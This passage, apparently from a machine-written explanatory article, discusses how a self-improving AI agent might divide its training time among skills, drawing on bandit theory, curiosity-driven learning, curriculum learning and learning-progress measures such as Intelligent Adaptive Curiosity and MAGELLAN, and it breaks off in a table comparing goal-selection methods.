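# How a self-directed AI agent should divide its effort among its own capabilities

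## What is the agent deciding when it chooses what to improve?

A self-directed AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues goals by taking actions such as running code, searching the web and sending messages, and that also takes part in its own training. Training uses computing time, which is limited. The agent therefore has to decide how to divide that time among the many capabilities it could improve, since any hour it uses on one is unavailable for the rest.

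Suppose an agent has 1,000 hours of computing time a month to improve itself. It has five skills, meaning capabilities it can practise and test separately: mathematics, code repair, web research, writing, and asking for clarification, which means noticing that a request is ambiguous and asking the user about it before starting work. In this made-up example, the agent's latest tests show that it solves 62% of the mathematics problems, repairs 55% of the broken programs, answers 40% of the research questions, writes an acceptable text 70% of the time, and asks for clarification in only 15% of the cases where it should. These success rates measure the agent's competence at each skill, but not how much another hour of practice would improve it. They are therefore not enough to decide whether the agent should work on its weakest skill, or on its strongest because users come for it.

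### What the agent can change about itself

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a combination of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and a scaffold (the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model). The agent can spend an hour of self-improvement on either part, and how long the result lasts depends on which part it changes.

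Changes to the weights have the broadest effect. If the agent trains on code repair, the effect is present in every later conversation, whatever the subject, and it may spill over into other skills for better or worse. Such training is slow and expensive, and Ren and colleagues note that anyone can revert a bad prompt, but a regression in the weights is very difficult to trace. The agent can go back to an older copy of itself, but it then loses whatever it has learned since. They advise trying a change in the scaffold first and training it into the weights only once it has proved stable. Even then, the training favours average behaviour and tends to drop rare tricks for recovering from errors.

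A library of tools and routines is quicker to extend. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves each new ability as a short program and calls it again when needed. Researchers call these stored routines "skills" too, which makes them easy to confuse with capabilities. Code repair is a capability, while a routine for reading test logs is a file that may improve code repair but often does not. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reports a benchmark on which routines written by people raised pass rates by 16.2 points and routines written by language models brought no measurable gain. Several newer methods are meant to close that gap.

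Memory works in much the same way. A note about a past failure, whether true or false, stays until someone deletes it. The agent can also edit its own program. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code, tests each new version on programming benchmarks and keeps an archive of the results. Editing the program can have wider effects than the other changes because it may alter how the agent makes all its later changes.

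Chen and colleagues order such changes by how long they persist. A revised answer is lost when the episode ends, a small weight update made mid-session lasts for that session, and changes to the library or the program accumulate indefinitely. Scaffold changes are easy to undo in principle, but once many agents share a library, a corrupted routine spreads, and deleting the original no longer helps much.

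The five-skill agent has to decide how much effort each skill gets and which part of itself that effort should change. Asking for clarification might need one new line in a prompt, which takes minutes to write and test, while mathematics might need weeks of training. Ren and colleagues list the choice between fixing the prompt, rewriting the tool and retraining as an open problem.

### The improvement loop

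Whatever the agent changes, the procedure has roughly the same shape each month.

1. **Test.** The agent attempts a set of tasks for each skill that it never trains on. Say this takes 50 of the 1,000 hours.
2. **Score.** It gives each skill a number for how much practice there seems to be worth. The number might be last month's gain, known as learning progress, or something it computes from the current success rate alone.
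3. **Divide.** An allocation rule turns the scores into shares of the remaining 950 hours.
4. **Train.** The agent practises each skill for its share of the time.
5. **Test again.** The difference between the two tests feeds the next round of scoring.

In the first month the agent has no history, so it gives every skill 190 hours. Mathematics improves by 2 points, code repair by 6, web research by 3, writing by 0 and clarification by 12. Suppose the agent then divides the second month's hours in proportion to those gains. Clarification gets about 496 hours, code repair 248, web research 124, mathematics 83 and writing none. Although this rule seems reasonable, it shuts writing out after a single month, because writing can't show a gain without hours and so gets none in later months.

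In step four of this loop, the agent often uses reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries something, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earned more reward. In code repair, for example, the agent writes many candidate fixes, some pass a test suite, and training makes fixes like those more likely.

An agent's curriculum is the set of tasks it trains on, along with their order and proportions. Someone can write the curriculum in advance or adjust it as the agent learns.

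Step three resembles a bandit problem, in which a player chooses among several slot machine arms with unknown payoffs. The player pulls one arm at a time and sees only what that arm pays, so learning about an uncertain arm means giving up a pull on the best arm so far. For the agent, the arms are skills and the payoffs are gains in competence.

### The objective

Comparing two ways of dividing the month takes a yardstick. The usual one is a weighted sum of final competences under a budget:

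$$\text{maximise } \sum_i w_i\,c_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad b_{\text{test}} + \sum_i b_i \le B$$

Here $c_i$ is the agent's competence on skill $i$ at the end of the period, $w_i$ is the skill's weight, or importance, $b_i$ is the time the agent spends practising it, $b_{\text{test}}$ is the time it spends testing itself, and $B$ is the total budget. Each $c_i$ depends on $b_i$ through a learning curve that the agent does not know beforehand. It can also depend on the time spent on other skills, since practice in code repair may help with mathematics. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, bases the premise of ordering tasks on this transfer of knowledge.

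The choice of weights can greatly change how the agent divides its hours. With equal weights of 0.2, the first month above was worth 4.6 points. If mathematics instead had a weight of 0.6 and the other four capabilities 0.1 each, the 2-point gain in mathematics would count as much as the 12-point gain in clarification (1.2 each). With the same test results, a rule that follows weighted gains would then give mathematics about 345 hours in the second month instead of 83. Who should set the weights is a separate question that no measurement of the agent can settle.

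The objective also shows why choosing what to learn differs from choosing how to do a given task. An agent repairing a program already has its goal and can quickly check whether the tests pass. During practice, passing or failing a problem doesn't tell the agent whether it is improving. It can complete a hundred easy repairs without learning anything, while an afternoon of failures may be the start of a real advance. The payoff is a change in future competence, which the agent can measure only at the next test, where its score also depends on which problems happen to come up.

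Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, borrow the term metacognition from psychology for this upper level, which monitors and steers the learning beneath it. They divide its planning into what to learn, which determines where resources go, and how to learn, which is the method. An agent could be excellent at the method and still spend a month on the wrong skill.

### Where the ideas come from

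Bandit theory is the oldest of the three lines of work that bear on this problem, and it began in medicine. In 1933 William Thompson wrote that it was cruel to run a drug trial without changing who gets which treatment as the evidence comes in. The name "bandit" dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied learning by sending mice through a T-shaped maze and then had people play a machine with two levers. The statistician Herbert Robbins studied sequential experiments in general in a 1952 paper. One of his motives, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), was that researchers consulted statisticians only after an experiment was over, if at all.

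The theory that followed measures a strategy by its regret, which is how much less it collects than the best strategy would have. The classical version assumes that a pull does not change later payoffs, which is true of slot machines. But practising a skill is supposed to change it, so the theory only partly fits an agent choosing which skill to improve.

The second line of research starts from curiosity. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, wanted a learner that would seek out experiences worth learning from. An earlier design of his rewarded the learner wherever its predictions failed, so that it would move on from a situation once it could predict it. This fails when part of the world is random, because the predictions there never improve and the reward never stops. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*,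 give the example of a robot that keeps running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce.

Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward expected improvement instead of error. One module predicted what the environment would do next, a second estimated how reliable those predictions were, and the reward was the change in that estimate. In an artificial world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic, prediction error on the deterministic part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. This was only one toy world, but he noted that the principle applies to choosing training examples for any learner. That is roughly what the five-skill agent needs, because a skill it cannot learn keeps looking like one with plenty of room for improvement.

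Oudeyer and colleagues applied the idea to robots, with infants as their model. Babies choose much of what they play with, and often prefer a bunch of keys to the toy an adult has picked out. Roboticists of the time mostly wrote the sequence of exercises by hand, from easy to hard. Oudeyer and colleagues argued that this was impractical, because a robot meant to learn thousands of tasks would need thousands of graded exercises and reward functions, and people are poor judges of what will be easy for a machine. Their own robot sat on a baby's play mat among objects it could learn to manipulate, and chose its activities by seeking learning progress. It started with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing.

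Curriculum learning, the third line, kept the teacher. Jeffrey Elman had argued in 1993 that a network learns a simple grammar better if it starts small, and other researchers seriously questioned his conclusions. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the idea a general definition. Let $P(z)$ be the distribution of examples that the learner should finally master. At stage $\lambda$ of training, which runs from 0 to 1, each example gets a weight $W_\lambda(z)$ between 0 and 1, and the learner draws its examples from

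$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z).$$

The sequence is a curriculum if no example's weight ever falls, the variety of examples (their entropy) keeps growing, and all the weights reach 1 at the end, so the learner finishes by training on $P$. In practice, training starts with easy examples and gradually adds harder ones.

To test this, Bengio and colleagues trained small neural networks to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Some networks began with an easy set of squares, circles and equilateral triangles and switched to the full set later. The best results came from switching after 128 passes through the data, half of the 256 allowed. To check whether the gain came simply from seeing more pictures, they also trained a network on both sets mixed together from the start. It did clearly worse, about as well as a network that switched after 16 passes.

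The definition orders the steps towards a target distribution $P$ that somebody has already chosen. But the agent with five skills, or someone acting for it, still has to decide how much of $P$ should be mathematics and how much should be writing.

### How much agents decide for themselves in 2026

People mostly make this decision for the agent. Liu and van der Schaar examined who makes each decision in several well-known systems. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model attempts problems, keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers and trains on it. People supply the problems, the answer key and the training recipe. Voyager keeps track of what it can do and proposes its own next task, and it outperformed a curriculum designed by experts. But it learns in the same way whatever the task. Liu and van der Schaar suspect that agents with more control over their own learning improve for longer,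 though they note that nobody has yet tested this systematically.

Little had changed by mid-2026. Chen and colleagues classified 1,250 papers from 2024 to early July 2026 and found that nearly all describe improvement against a fixed outside measure, with automatic scoring and people checking the outcome. Ren and colleagues still list as future work agents that seek out valuable experiences themselves instead of waiting for people to prepare tasks. Some training methods let a model invent its own problems, but these work best where a program can check the answers, so people still decide what counts as success.

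A-Evolve-Training, the most independent system in the Chen and colleagues survey, ran the whole later stage of training for a model with 30 billion parameters. Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and the recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, all without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry had 0.87, and placed 8th of roughly 4,000. Partway through, it detected that its internal test score was rising while its outside results were not improving, and it began to count a high internal score against a candidate. The system directed its own work within steps two to five of the loop, but people still set the goal and the range of permitted changes.

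In the running case, people in 2026 would normally write the list of five skills, build the tests and set the weights, and the agent would get some say over how the hours are spent. There may be unpublished exceptions, since the most advanced work happens inside companies that publish only part of what they do.

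## How would a learner that knew its own learning curves divide its time?

Dividing time among skills is hard mainly because the agent doesn't know how much an hour of practice will improve each one. An agent that knew the exact learning curve for every skill wouldn't need to test itself and could use all its time for practice. No real agent knows its curves exactly, but the ideal case gives a standard for judging practical rules, some of which fail even with perfect information.

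Manuel Lopes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer described this case in 2012 as the problem of a "strategic student", who has several topics to learn, limited time, and a mean score to maximise. Son and Sethi (2006), in *Metacognitive Control and Optimal Learning*, had already posed much the same problem, with each topic weighted by its importance. A third version, from the psychology of curiosity, weights each thing a person might learn by the chance of meeting it again. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, show that the second and third versions are identical if a topic's importance is its chance of coming up in the test. This suggests that an agent's weight for each skill could be the share of future requests that will need it.

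### Giving each hour to the largest gain

Assume for now that the skills are independent, so an hour on one does nothing for the others, and that returns diminish, so each hour on a skill adds no more than the hour before. Let $g_i(k)$ be the points that the $k$-th hour adds to skill $i$, and $w_i$ the skill's weight. After $n_i$ hours on that skill, the next one is worth

$$w_i\,g_i(n_i+1).$$

The learner works this out for every skill, gives the next hour to the skill where it is largest, and repeats until the budget runs out. Computer scientists call such a rule greedy because the learner always takes the best immediate gain and never looks further ahead.

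Take two skills with equal weights, whose successive hours add these points:

| Skill | 1st hour | 2nd hour | 3rd hour | 4th hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Under the greedy rule, the first of four hours goes to A, for a gain of 20, and the next two go to B, for gains of 12 and 11. A's second hour and B's third would each add 10, so the fourth hour can go to either, for a total of 53. The five possible whole-hour splits, from all on B to all on A, give totals of 42, 53, 53, 47 and 37, so 53 is the best possible.

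An exchange argument shows that when each skill's gains only shrink with practice, no plan with the same number of hours beats the greedy one. Any different plan must give some skill, A, more hours than the greedy plan does and another skill, B, fewer. Moving that plan's last hour on A to B can't lower the total. The greedy plan includes the hour gained on B, and when the greedy rule picked it, A's next hour was also available and was worth no more. The hour given up on A is either that one or a later one, so it is worth no more either. Repeating such swaps turns the other plan into the greedy one without ever lowering the total.

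If the learner can divide its time as finely as it likes, the same reasoning gives a neat condition for the best plan. Whenever the last minute on one skill gains more than the last minute on another, moving a minute across raises the total. At the optimum no such move is left, so

$$w_i\,c_i'(b_i) = \lambda \ \text{ if } b_i > 0, \qquad w_i\,c_i'(0) \le \lambda \ \text{ if } b_i = 0.$$

Here $c_i'(b_i)$ is the slope of skill $i$'s learning curve after $b_i$ hours of practice. $\lambda$ is the same for every skill that gets any time, and it is the gain per hour from a small increase in the budget. In the example, $\lambda$ is about 10 points an hour, so a fifth hour would add about 10 points.

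Equal marginal gains do not require equal hours or equal competence. If B's weight doubles, the tie disappears and B gets three of the four hours. The rule also does not always favour the weakest skill. Son and Sethi found that with diminishing returns the best plan gives more time to items that start at a lower level. That makes sense when the items share one learning curve, because the lower ones are on its steeper part. But an agent that scores 15% on asking for clarification and 62% on mathematics has no reason to think that the two skills have learning curves of the same shape.

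The rule also applies to groups. *Team Formation for Scheduling Educational Material in Massive Online Classes* (2017) considers a class whose students need different amounts of each topic, and finds that a teacher gets an optimal schedule by always picking the topic that adds the most benefit for the group.

### Skills that pay late

Now add a skill C whose first two hours gain nothing and whose third gains 45. With four hours, the greedy rule still gains only 53, because it never chooses C while C's next hour gains nothing. Three hours on C and one on A would gain 65.

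The proof fails here because it relied on each hour being worth no more than the one before. If the learner starts with two hours each on A and B, moving one hour to C loses 10 points and moving a second loses 11 more. C adds its 45 points only after the third move, which loses another 12. A learner that tried out changes an hour at a time would wrongly conclude that its plan was already the best one.

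C is an extreme case of an S-shaped learning curve, which is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. An agent could have such a curve if a proof needs four techniques at once, because its success rate would stay at zero after it had learned the first three. A pass/fail test can also cause the flat start, because a program that is nearly right fails just like one that is completely wrong.

Whether C is worth starting depends on how much time there is:

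| Hours available | Greedy total | Best total | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 1 on A, 1 on B |
| 3 | 43 | 45 | 3 on C |
| 4 | 53 | 65 | 3 on C, 1 on A |
| 6 | 72 | 88 | 3 on C, 1 on A, 2 on B |

The learner should spend time on C only if it has at least three hours. This choice depends on how far ahead the learner plans, which may be less than the time it has. A learner with six hours that plans only two hours at a time never has a reason to start C, and finishes with the greedy total of 72. Similarly, an agent that makes a new plan every month could miss any skill that takes two months to become worth the effort, even if the agent runs for years.

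*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about rules that follow recent learning progress. Such a rule maximises progress one step at a time, while the best decision counts expected progress over all remaining steps. The paper gives three conditions that together make the greedy rule optimal: all tasks matter equally, training on one does not immediately affect the others, and training now does not change what later training can gain. The third is stricter than necessary, at least when the curves are known. Each hour on A reduces what the next hour on A can gain, yet the greedy rule is still optimal for A and B. It can fail when an hour of training makes later hours more valuable.

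One natural fix is to judge a skill by its average gain over a run of hours. C then counts as 15 points an hour for three hours, which ranks below A's first hour but above anything on B, so a learner with four hours finds the 65-point plan. But a learner with three hours takes A's first hour for 20 points, has too little time left for C, and ends with 43 points instead of 45.

An exact method does exist. Let $c_i(k)$ be the competence on skill $i$ after $k$ hours, and $V_i(h)$ the best weighted total that the first $i$ skills can reach in $h$ hours, starting from $V_0(h)=0$. Then

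$$V_i(h) = \max_{0 \le k \le h}\big[\,w_i\,c_i(k) + V_{i-1}(h-k)\,\big].$$

The learner adds one skill at a time and, for each possible budget, tries every number of hours on the new skill. This is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. *Optimal Strategy for Item Presentation in a Learning Process*, an early operations research paper, used it to choose which of $n$ items to teach a student in each of $N$ trials, where the student either has or hasn't learned an item. For five skills and 950 hours, the learner's calculation takes about two million small sums, which a laptop does in a moment. The calculation is therefore easy for independent skills, even when the curves are awkward, but the agent can't do it without knowing its curves.

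S-shaped curves can also make the best plan change abruptly as the budget grows. For example, suppose successive hours on each of two identical skills add 5, 10, 20, 10 and 5 points. With four hours, the best plan is to spend them all on one skill, which gains 45 points, while an even split gains 30. With six hours, the best plan is three on each, for 70 points, so the first skill loses an hour even though the learner has more time. Son and Sethi studied the logistic, a standard S-shaped curve, and report that the best division varies with the available time "in complex and surprising ways". They suggest that learners could pick up good habits where returns diminish, but would find it much harder where they don't.

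### When easy topics should come first

The 2012 paper is often cited for showing that a strategic student should work from easy topics to hard ones, but the result depends on conditions. Lopes and Montesano later wrote in a survey, *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), that the greedy choice is close to optimal if the student knows the gains from studying each topic and those gains diminish. The greedy choice is to work at each moment on the topic with the steepest learning curve. The student's time therefore shifts from simpler topics to more complex ones, and a student with very little time skips some topics altogether. An "easy" topic here is one the student can improve at quickly, not one it already does well at.

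For independent skills, though, the order has no effect on the final score. Two hours on A and two on B earn 53 points in any sequence. Starting with the steepest skill is useful in case time runs out early, because the greedy plan for A and B gives the best possible score after every hour. Similarly, a learner that plans to spend three hours on C and one on A should do A first, so that an interruption after two hours would leave it with 20 points instead of none. Order matters more when learning an easy skill makes a harder one quicker to learn, but those skills are not independent.

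A weaker guarantee holds for some skills that depend on one another. Suppose that practice never does harm and that skills overlap, so practice on one leaves less to gain from another. Mathematicians call functions with this overlap property submodular. Lopes and Montesano cite a 1978 theorem by George Nemhauser and colleagues showing that the greedy choice then earns at least $1 - 1/e$ of the best possible total, or about 63%. The guarantee does not cover thresholds or skills that help one another, and in those cases the greedy choice can do worse than choosing at random. If C mattered a hundred times as much as A or B, the greedy learner with four hours would still earn 53 points out of a possible 4,520.

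Optimistic summaries of the 2012 result need to be read with this in mind. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity and learning*, write that following learning progress is "quasi-optimal for important classes of learner models", which leaves open whether a given learner belongs to one of them. They also describe a trial with 400 seven- and eight-year-olds from 11 schools, in which software taught arithmetic by favouring the exercises on which each child's errors were falling fastest. Children taught this way reached harder exercises and improved more between the first and last tests than children who followed a sequence written by an expert teacher. But the software also used a rough order of difficulty supplied by a teacher, and opened new exercise types when progress on the old ones levelled off, so the trial is good evidence for that combination but weaker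 evidence for the greedy rule alone.

### How people divide their study time

Psychologists reached similar conclusions by watching students. For years the leading theory held that people study whatever is furthest from being learned until they reach a set standard. Metcalfe and Kornell (2005), in *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation*, point out that such a student could spend unlimited time on an item that nobody can learn. In their model, people skip what they already know, start with the easiest remaining items, and move on to harder ones later. They stay with an item while they feel they are learning quickly and leave it when that rate approaches zero.

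In this model, the rate of learning at which people give up is higher when time is short or when there are many easy alternatives, and lower for things they care about. The ideal learner's condition can be rewritten as $c_i'(b_i) = \lambda / w_i$, so the learner likewise leaves a skill sooner when an hour is worth more elsewhere and later when the skill has a large weight.

The evidence is strongest for skipping what the learner already knows. In one of Metcalfe and Kornell's experiments, 24 students saw general-knowledge questions and chose half of them to study for a test. 22 of the 24 chose questions that were harder, on average, than the ones they left out. An experiment that Richard Atkinson published in 1972 suggests that people could learn more by also skipping what they are furthest from knowing. Students who chose their own vocabulary words learned about as much as students for whom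 a computer removed the words they already knew. Another group learned more when the computer also removed the words they were furthest from knowing.

A later experiment, *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, let people choose freely among four activities, one of which was impossible to learn. Of the people whose choices followed their learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable activities, compared with 35% of those whose choices followed their success rate. The researchers grouped people by how they chose rather than assigning them a strategy, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

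A learner that leaves an activity when progress stops won't spend long on the impossible one, but it would also leave C after an hour or two. Metcalfe and Kornell allow for returning to a stalled item later, when fresh practice may work again. That helps when the student is merely tired of the item. But the first two hours on C look exactly like two hours on something unlearnable, and only a learner that already knew C's learning curve could tell them apart.

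## How can an agent measure what it is learning?

An agent that doesn't know its learning curves has to estimate them from its own results. The standard estimate is learning progress, the change in competence between two tests of the same skill. But when the tests are small, that change is mostly luck. Even an accurate measurement only shows how much past practice helped, and the agent has to decide based on how much further practice would help.

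### Why surprise is a poor guide

An agent that seeks prediction error, a seemingly simpler signal, gets stuck on anything random, like the robot that keeps running into a wall. The better-known example is now the "noisy TV", in which an agent rewarded for surprise finds a television showing static and watches it forever. Hou, An and Du (2025) point out in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that the television need not be on at the start, because an agent with the remote control can make its own noise by pressing a button.

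Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, work out exactly what goes wrong. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown rules of the environment, $h_t$ for everything the agent has seen so far, and $s_t$ for what it sees next. For an ideal predictor, the average surprise is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{surprise}] = I(s_t;\theta\mid h_t) + H(s_t\mid h_t,\theta).$$

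The expected surprise of an observation is the sum of two terms. The first is the information gain, which is how much the observation should reduce the agent's uncertainty about the rules. The second is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the rules perfectly. Learning shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, so an agent that seeks surprise eventually seeks only randomness.

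Elmoznino and colleagues also trained agents to play Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden code of coloured pegs and is told how close each guess was. With accurate feedback, rewarding surprise worked about as well as rewarding success at the game. The researchers then picked one colour per game and scrambled the feedback on any guess that used it. In that version, the agent rewarded for surprise did worse than one that guessed at random.

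For the agent with five skills, the closest equivalent of prediction error is its failure rate. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of its web research questions, the agent will fail those questions however much it practises. A rule that assigns practice wherever the agent fails most would keep assigning practice to them.

### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Rewarding a fall in error, as Schmidhuber proposed, avoids the noisy TV problem. But the obvious way to measure that fall, comparing the robot's error now with its error a minute ago, can reward a robot that has learned nothing. If the robot stops gripping objects and starts on something easier, its error drops anyway. Oudeyer and colleagues note that such a robot would earn its reward by switching between activities. It needs to compare its errors in similar situations, without having been told which situations are similar.

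Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, works this out as it goes:

1. **Store.** After each action, the robot records what it sensed, what it did and what happened. At first all these examples belong to a single region.
2. **Split.** When a region holds more than a set number of examples, the algorithm cuts it in two along one dimension, such as the pitch of a sound the robot makes. It chooses the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
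3. **Predict.** Each region has its own small predictor, trained only on that region's examples. Keeping the predictors separate also stops new learning in one region from overwriting old learning in another.
4. **Measure.** Each region keeps a list of its prediction errors. The algorithm averages about 25 recent errors and compares the result with the same average from 15 examples earlier. The fall between the two is the region's learning progress.
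5. **Act.** The robot considers a set of possible actions, finds the region each one belongs to, and takes the action whose region has the highest recent progress. Some of the time it acts at random instead, which brings in fresh examples from regions it has neglected.

Baranes and Oudeyer (2009), in *R-IAC*, write the fourth step as a simpler formula. Take the last $\zeta$ errors in a region and divide them into an older half and a newer half. Then

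$$LP = \frac{1}{\zeta}\Big(\sum_{\text{older half}} e_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{newer half}} e_i\Big),$$

which is positive when the errors are falling.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a simulated robot with two wheels and a loudspeaker, in a room with a toy. The robot had to predict how far away the toy would be after each action. Sounds in one band of pitches made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was nearly always zero. Sounds in a second band kept the toy still, so the distance depended on how the robot had driven. Sounds in a third band made the toy move at random. Starting with no information about these effects, the robot tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on the sounds that brought the toy to it, and later moved to the sounds that kept the toy still. It rarely made the sounds that moved the toy at random.

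In 100 runs of the simulation, the curious robot reached its best accuracy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. Accuracy here means how well the robot predicted distances in the band where driving mattered. The random robot was ahead at first, because a third of its actions fell in that band while the curious robot was still concentrating on the easy one.

The split in step two ignores learning progress, even though the rest of the algorithm is built around it. Baranes and Oudeyer changed the split to make progress in the two halves as different as possible. They also kept the larger regions in use after splitting them, and had the robot choose regions with a probability that depends on their progress instead of always choosing the one with the most progress. The new version learned much better in a space where most situations were either trivial or unlearnable.

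How tasks are grouped into regions matters for language agents too. "Mathematics" is a region that people defined. If the agent gets 10 points better at algebra and 10 points worse at geometry, a test that weights them equally shows no progress.

### From prediction error to competence

The robot was learning to predict, while the five-skill agent is learning to get things done. Later methods therefore mostly track the success rate. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, set out the definitions. If $P_t(g)$ is the agent's chance of succeeding at a goal $g$ after $t$ training episodes, the quantity it would like to know is its future progress over the next $k$ episodes of practice,

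$$LP_t(g) = P_{t+k}(g) - P_t(g).$$

Nobody can observe this in advance, so most methods assume that the near future will resemble the recent past and use

$$LP_t(g) \approx P_t(g) - P_{t-k}(g).$$

Many methods use the absolute value of learning progress, $|P_t(g) - P_{t-k}(g)|$. Suppose the agent's mathematics score falls 6 points during a month of work on code repair. Its learning progress in mathematics is then −6, and a rule that rewards only gains would assign no practice to mathematics. A rule that uses the absolute value would assign some, on the assumption that the agent can quickly relearn what it has forgotten. That assumption is usually sensible, but if the practice itself caused the decline, perhaps because the training problems are bad, the rule assigns more of that practice.

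*Learning progress* normally compares how well the agent does at a task straight away. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests instead comparing how well it does after a short time to adapt to each task, which would suit an agent that improves by trying things out while doing a task. The paper leaves this version for future work.

### When past progress misleads

Past progress is a good guide to future progress only while the learning curve stays roughly straight. An agent that has just mastered a skill still shows high progress for a while, because the measurement window includes results from when it was improving, so it keeps practising something it can already do. A longer window makes this worse, while a shorter one gives a noisier estimate because it contains fewer results.

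The opposite mistake is more serious. The agent sees no progress on a skill, such as skill C, that would improve later with practice. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* notes that past progress gives no reason to prefer one task over another when the agent has never succeeded at either.

The paper addresses this with outside knowledge from a language model. Before training begins, the model reads descriptions of the tasks and estimates which other tasks a learner can normally do before direct practice on a given task starts to help. If the agent later does well on those, the method treats the given task as within reach, even though the agent still fails at it. The estimate can be wrong, but it gives the agent some basis for choosing among tasks that all score zero.

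An agent's estimates can also go out of date, because it usually updates its estimate for a skill only when it practises that skill. If it last practised writing in March, its estimate for writing is from March, even though training on other things may have changed its writing since. Testing every skill regularly fixes this but takes extra effort.

### How many trials a measurement takes

The price is high because success rates are noisy. If the agent's true chance of success on a skill is $p$ and each test has $n$ independent trials, the difference between two tests has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of

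$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 20 trials per test and a success rate of 50%, the standard error of the difference between two test scores is about 0.16, or 16 percentage points. For a skill that hasn't changed, ordinary learning progress averages zero because upward and downward errors cancel out. Absolute progress counts both kinds of error, so it averages about 0.8 times the standard error, or about 0.13. Counting only gains halves this false signal.

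In the first month of the running example, the agent's five skills gained 2, 6, 3, 0 and 12 points. With tests of this size, if all five skills had success rates near 50% and none had changed, the largest of the five measured changes would still average about 25 points. An agent that used these tests to divide its second month among the skills would be choosing almost at random.

The noise also varies with the success rate. When the agent's ability has not changed, measured absolute progress still averages about 0.05 for a skill with a 5% success rate and 0.13 for one at 50%. With small tests, a rule based on absolute progress therefore tends to favour skills the agent succeeds at about half the time, whether or not it is learning them. Some methods favour such skills on purpose, but here the preference comes from measurement noise.

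Adding trials reduces the standard error slowly, because it falls with the square root of $n$. Reducing it from 0.16 to 0.025 takes about 800 trials per test. The agent could then detect the gains of 6 and 12 points, but those of 2 and 3 would still be hard to distinguish from chance. Testing five skills this way takes 4,000 attempts every month. The 50 hours set aside for testing would allow 45 seconds per attempt, which may be enough for a short mathematics problem. But if a web research question takes ten minutes, 800 of them take 133 hours, more than twice the time set aside for all five skills.

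Some improvements take less effort. The agent can use the same problems in both tests, so that it doesn't mistake easier or harder problems for a change in its competence. It can also include its results from practice, and fit a trend through many results instead of comparing two. This smoothing makes the estimate steadier but slower to reflect a change.

Hou and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with prediction errors. Their method rewards an agent when its current model of the world predicts an observation better than the previous version did. They prove that a comparison based on a single sample of the old model can be negative even when the agent has learned something. So they train a second network to estimate the old model's *expected* error, and compare the new error with that. On random static the two are equal on average, so the reward averages zero. The proof assumes well-behaved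 Gaussian noise, but agents using the method also explored more of a 3D maze containing a noisy TV than agents using earlier methods did.

### MAGELLAN

So far the agent has had five skills to measure. Gaven and colleagues studied a language model learner with 25,000 goals. Their system, MAGELLAN, learns to predict the agent's chance of success from the wording of a goal, instead of measuring progress on each goal separately. A result on one goal therefore also changes the estimates for similar ones.

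The experiments used Little-Zoo, a small text world. A goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a list of the objects present. The agent grows a plant by watering a seed, a herbivore by feeding it a grown plant, and a carnivore by feeding it a grown herbivore. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, 16% only involved picking something up, 3.2% involved growing a plant, 0.7% a herbivore and 0.1% a carnivore. Some impossible goals are obvious, such as growing a desk, but others are harder to spot, such as growing a coyote when the scene has no water.

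Training lasted 500,000 episodes, an average of 20 attempts per goal. An agent that kept a separate record for each goal would therefore finish training with about as much data on a typical goal as the 20-trial tests above provide, and most of that data would be about impossible goals.

MAGELLAN's predictor uses the same language model as the agent, with its own small set of trainable weights. It reads the goal, and a small added network turns the model's internal representation into a probability of success. The predictor trains on the outcomes of recent episodes. The system also stores older copies of it, and computes absolute progress by asking the current copy and an old copy about the same goal:

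$$\widehat{ALP}_t(g) = \big|\,C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{old}}(g)\,\big|.$$

Here $C$ is the predicted chance of success. The agent picks some goals uniformly at random and the rest in proportion to this score. The uniform share starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with three other ways of choosing goals, running each one 8 times with different random seeds:

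| Method | How it chooses goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | At random | Did not master every category |
| Online-ALP | Absolute progress, tracked separately for each goal | Did not master every category |
| EK-Online-ALP | Absolute progress, tracked for five groups that experts defined | Mastered the categories fastest |
| MAGELLAN | Absolute progress from the learned predictor | At least 90% success in every category |

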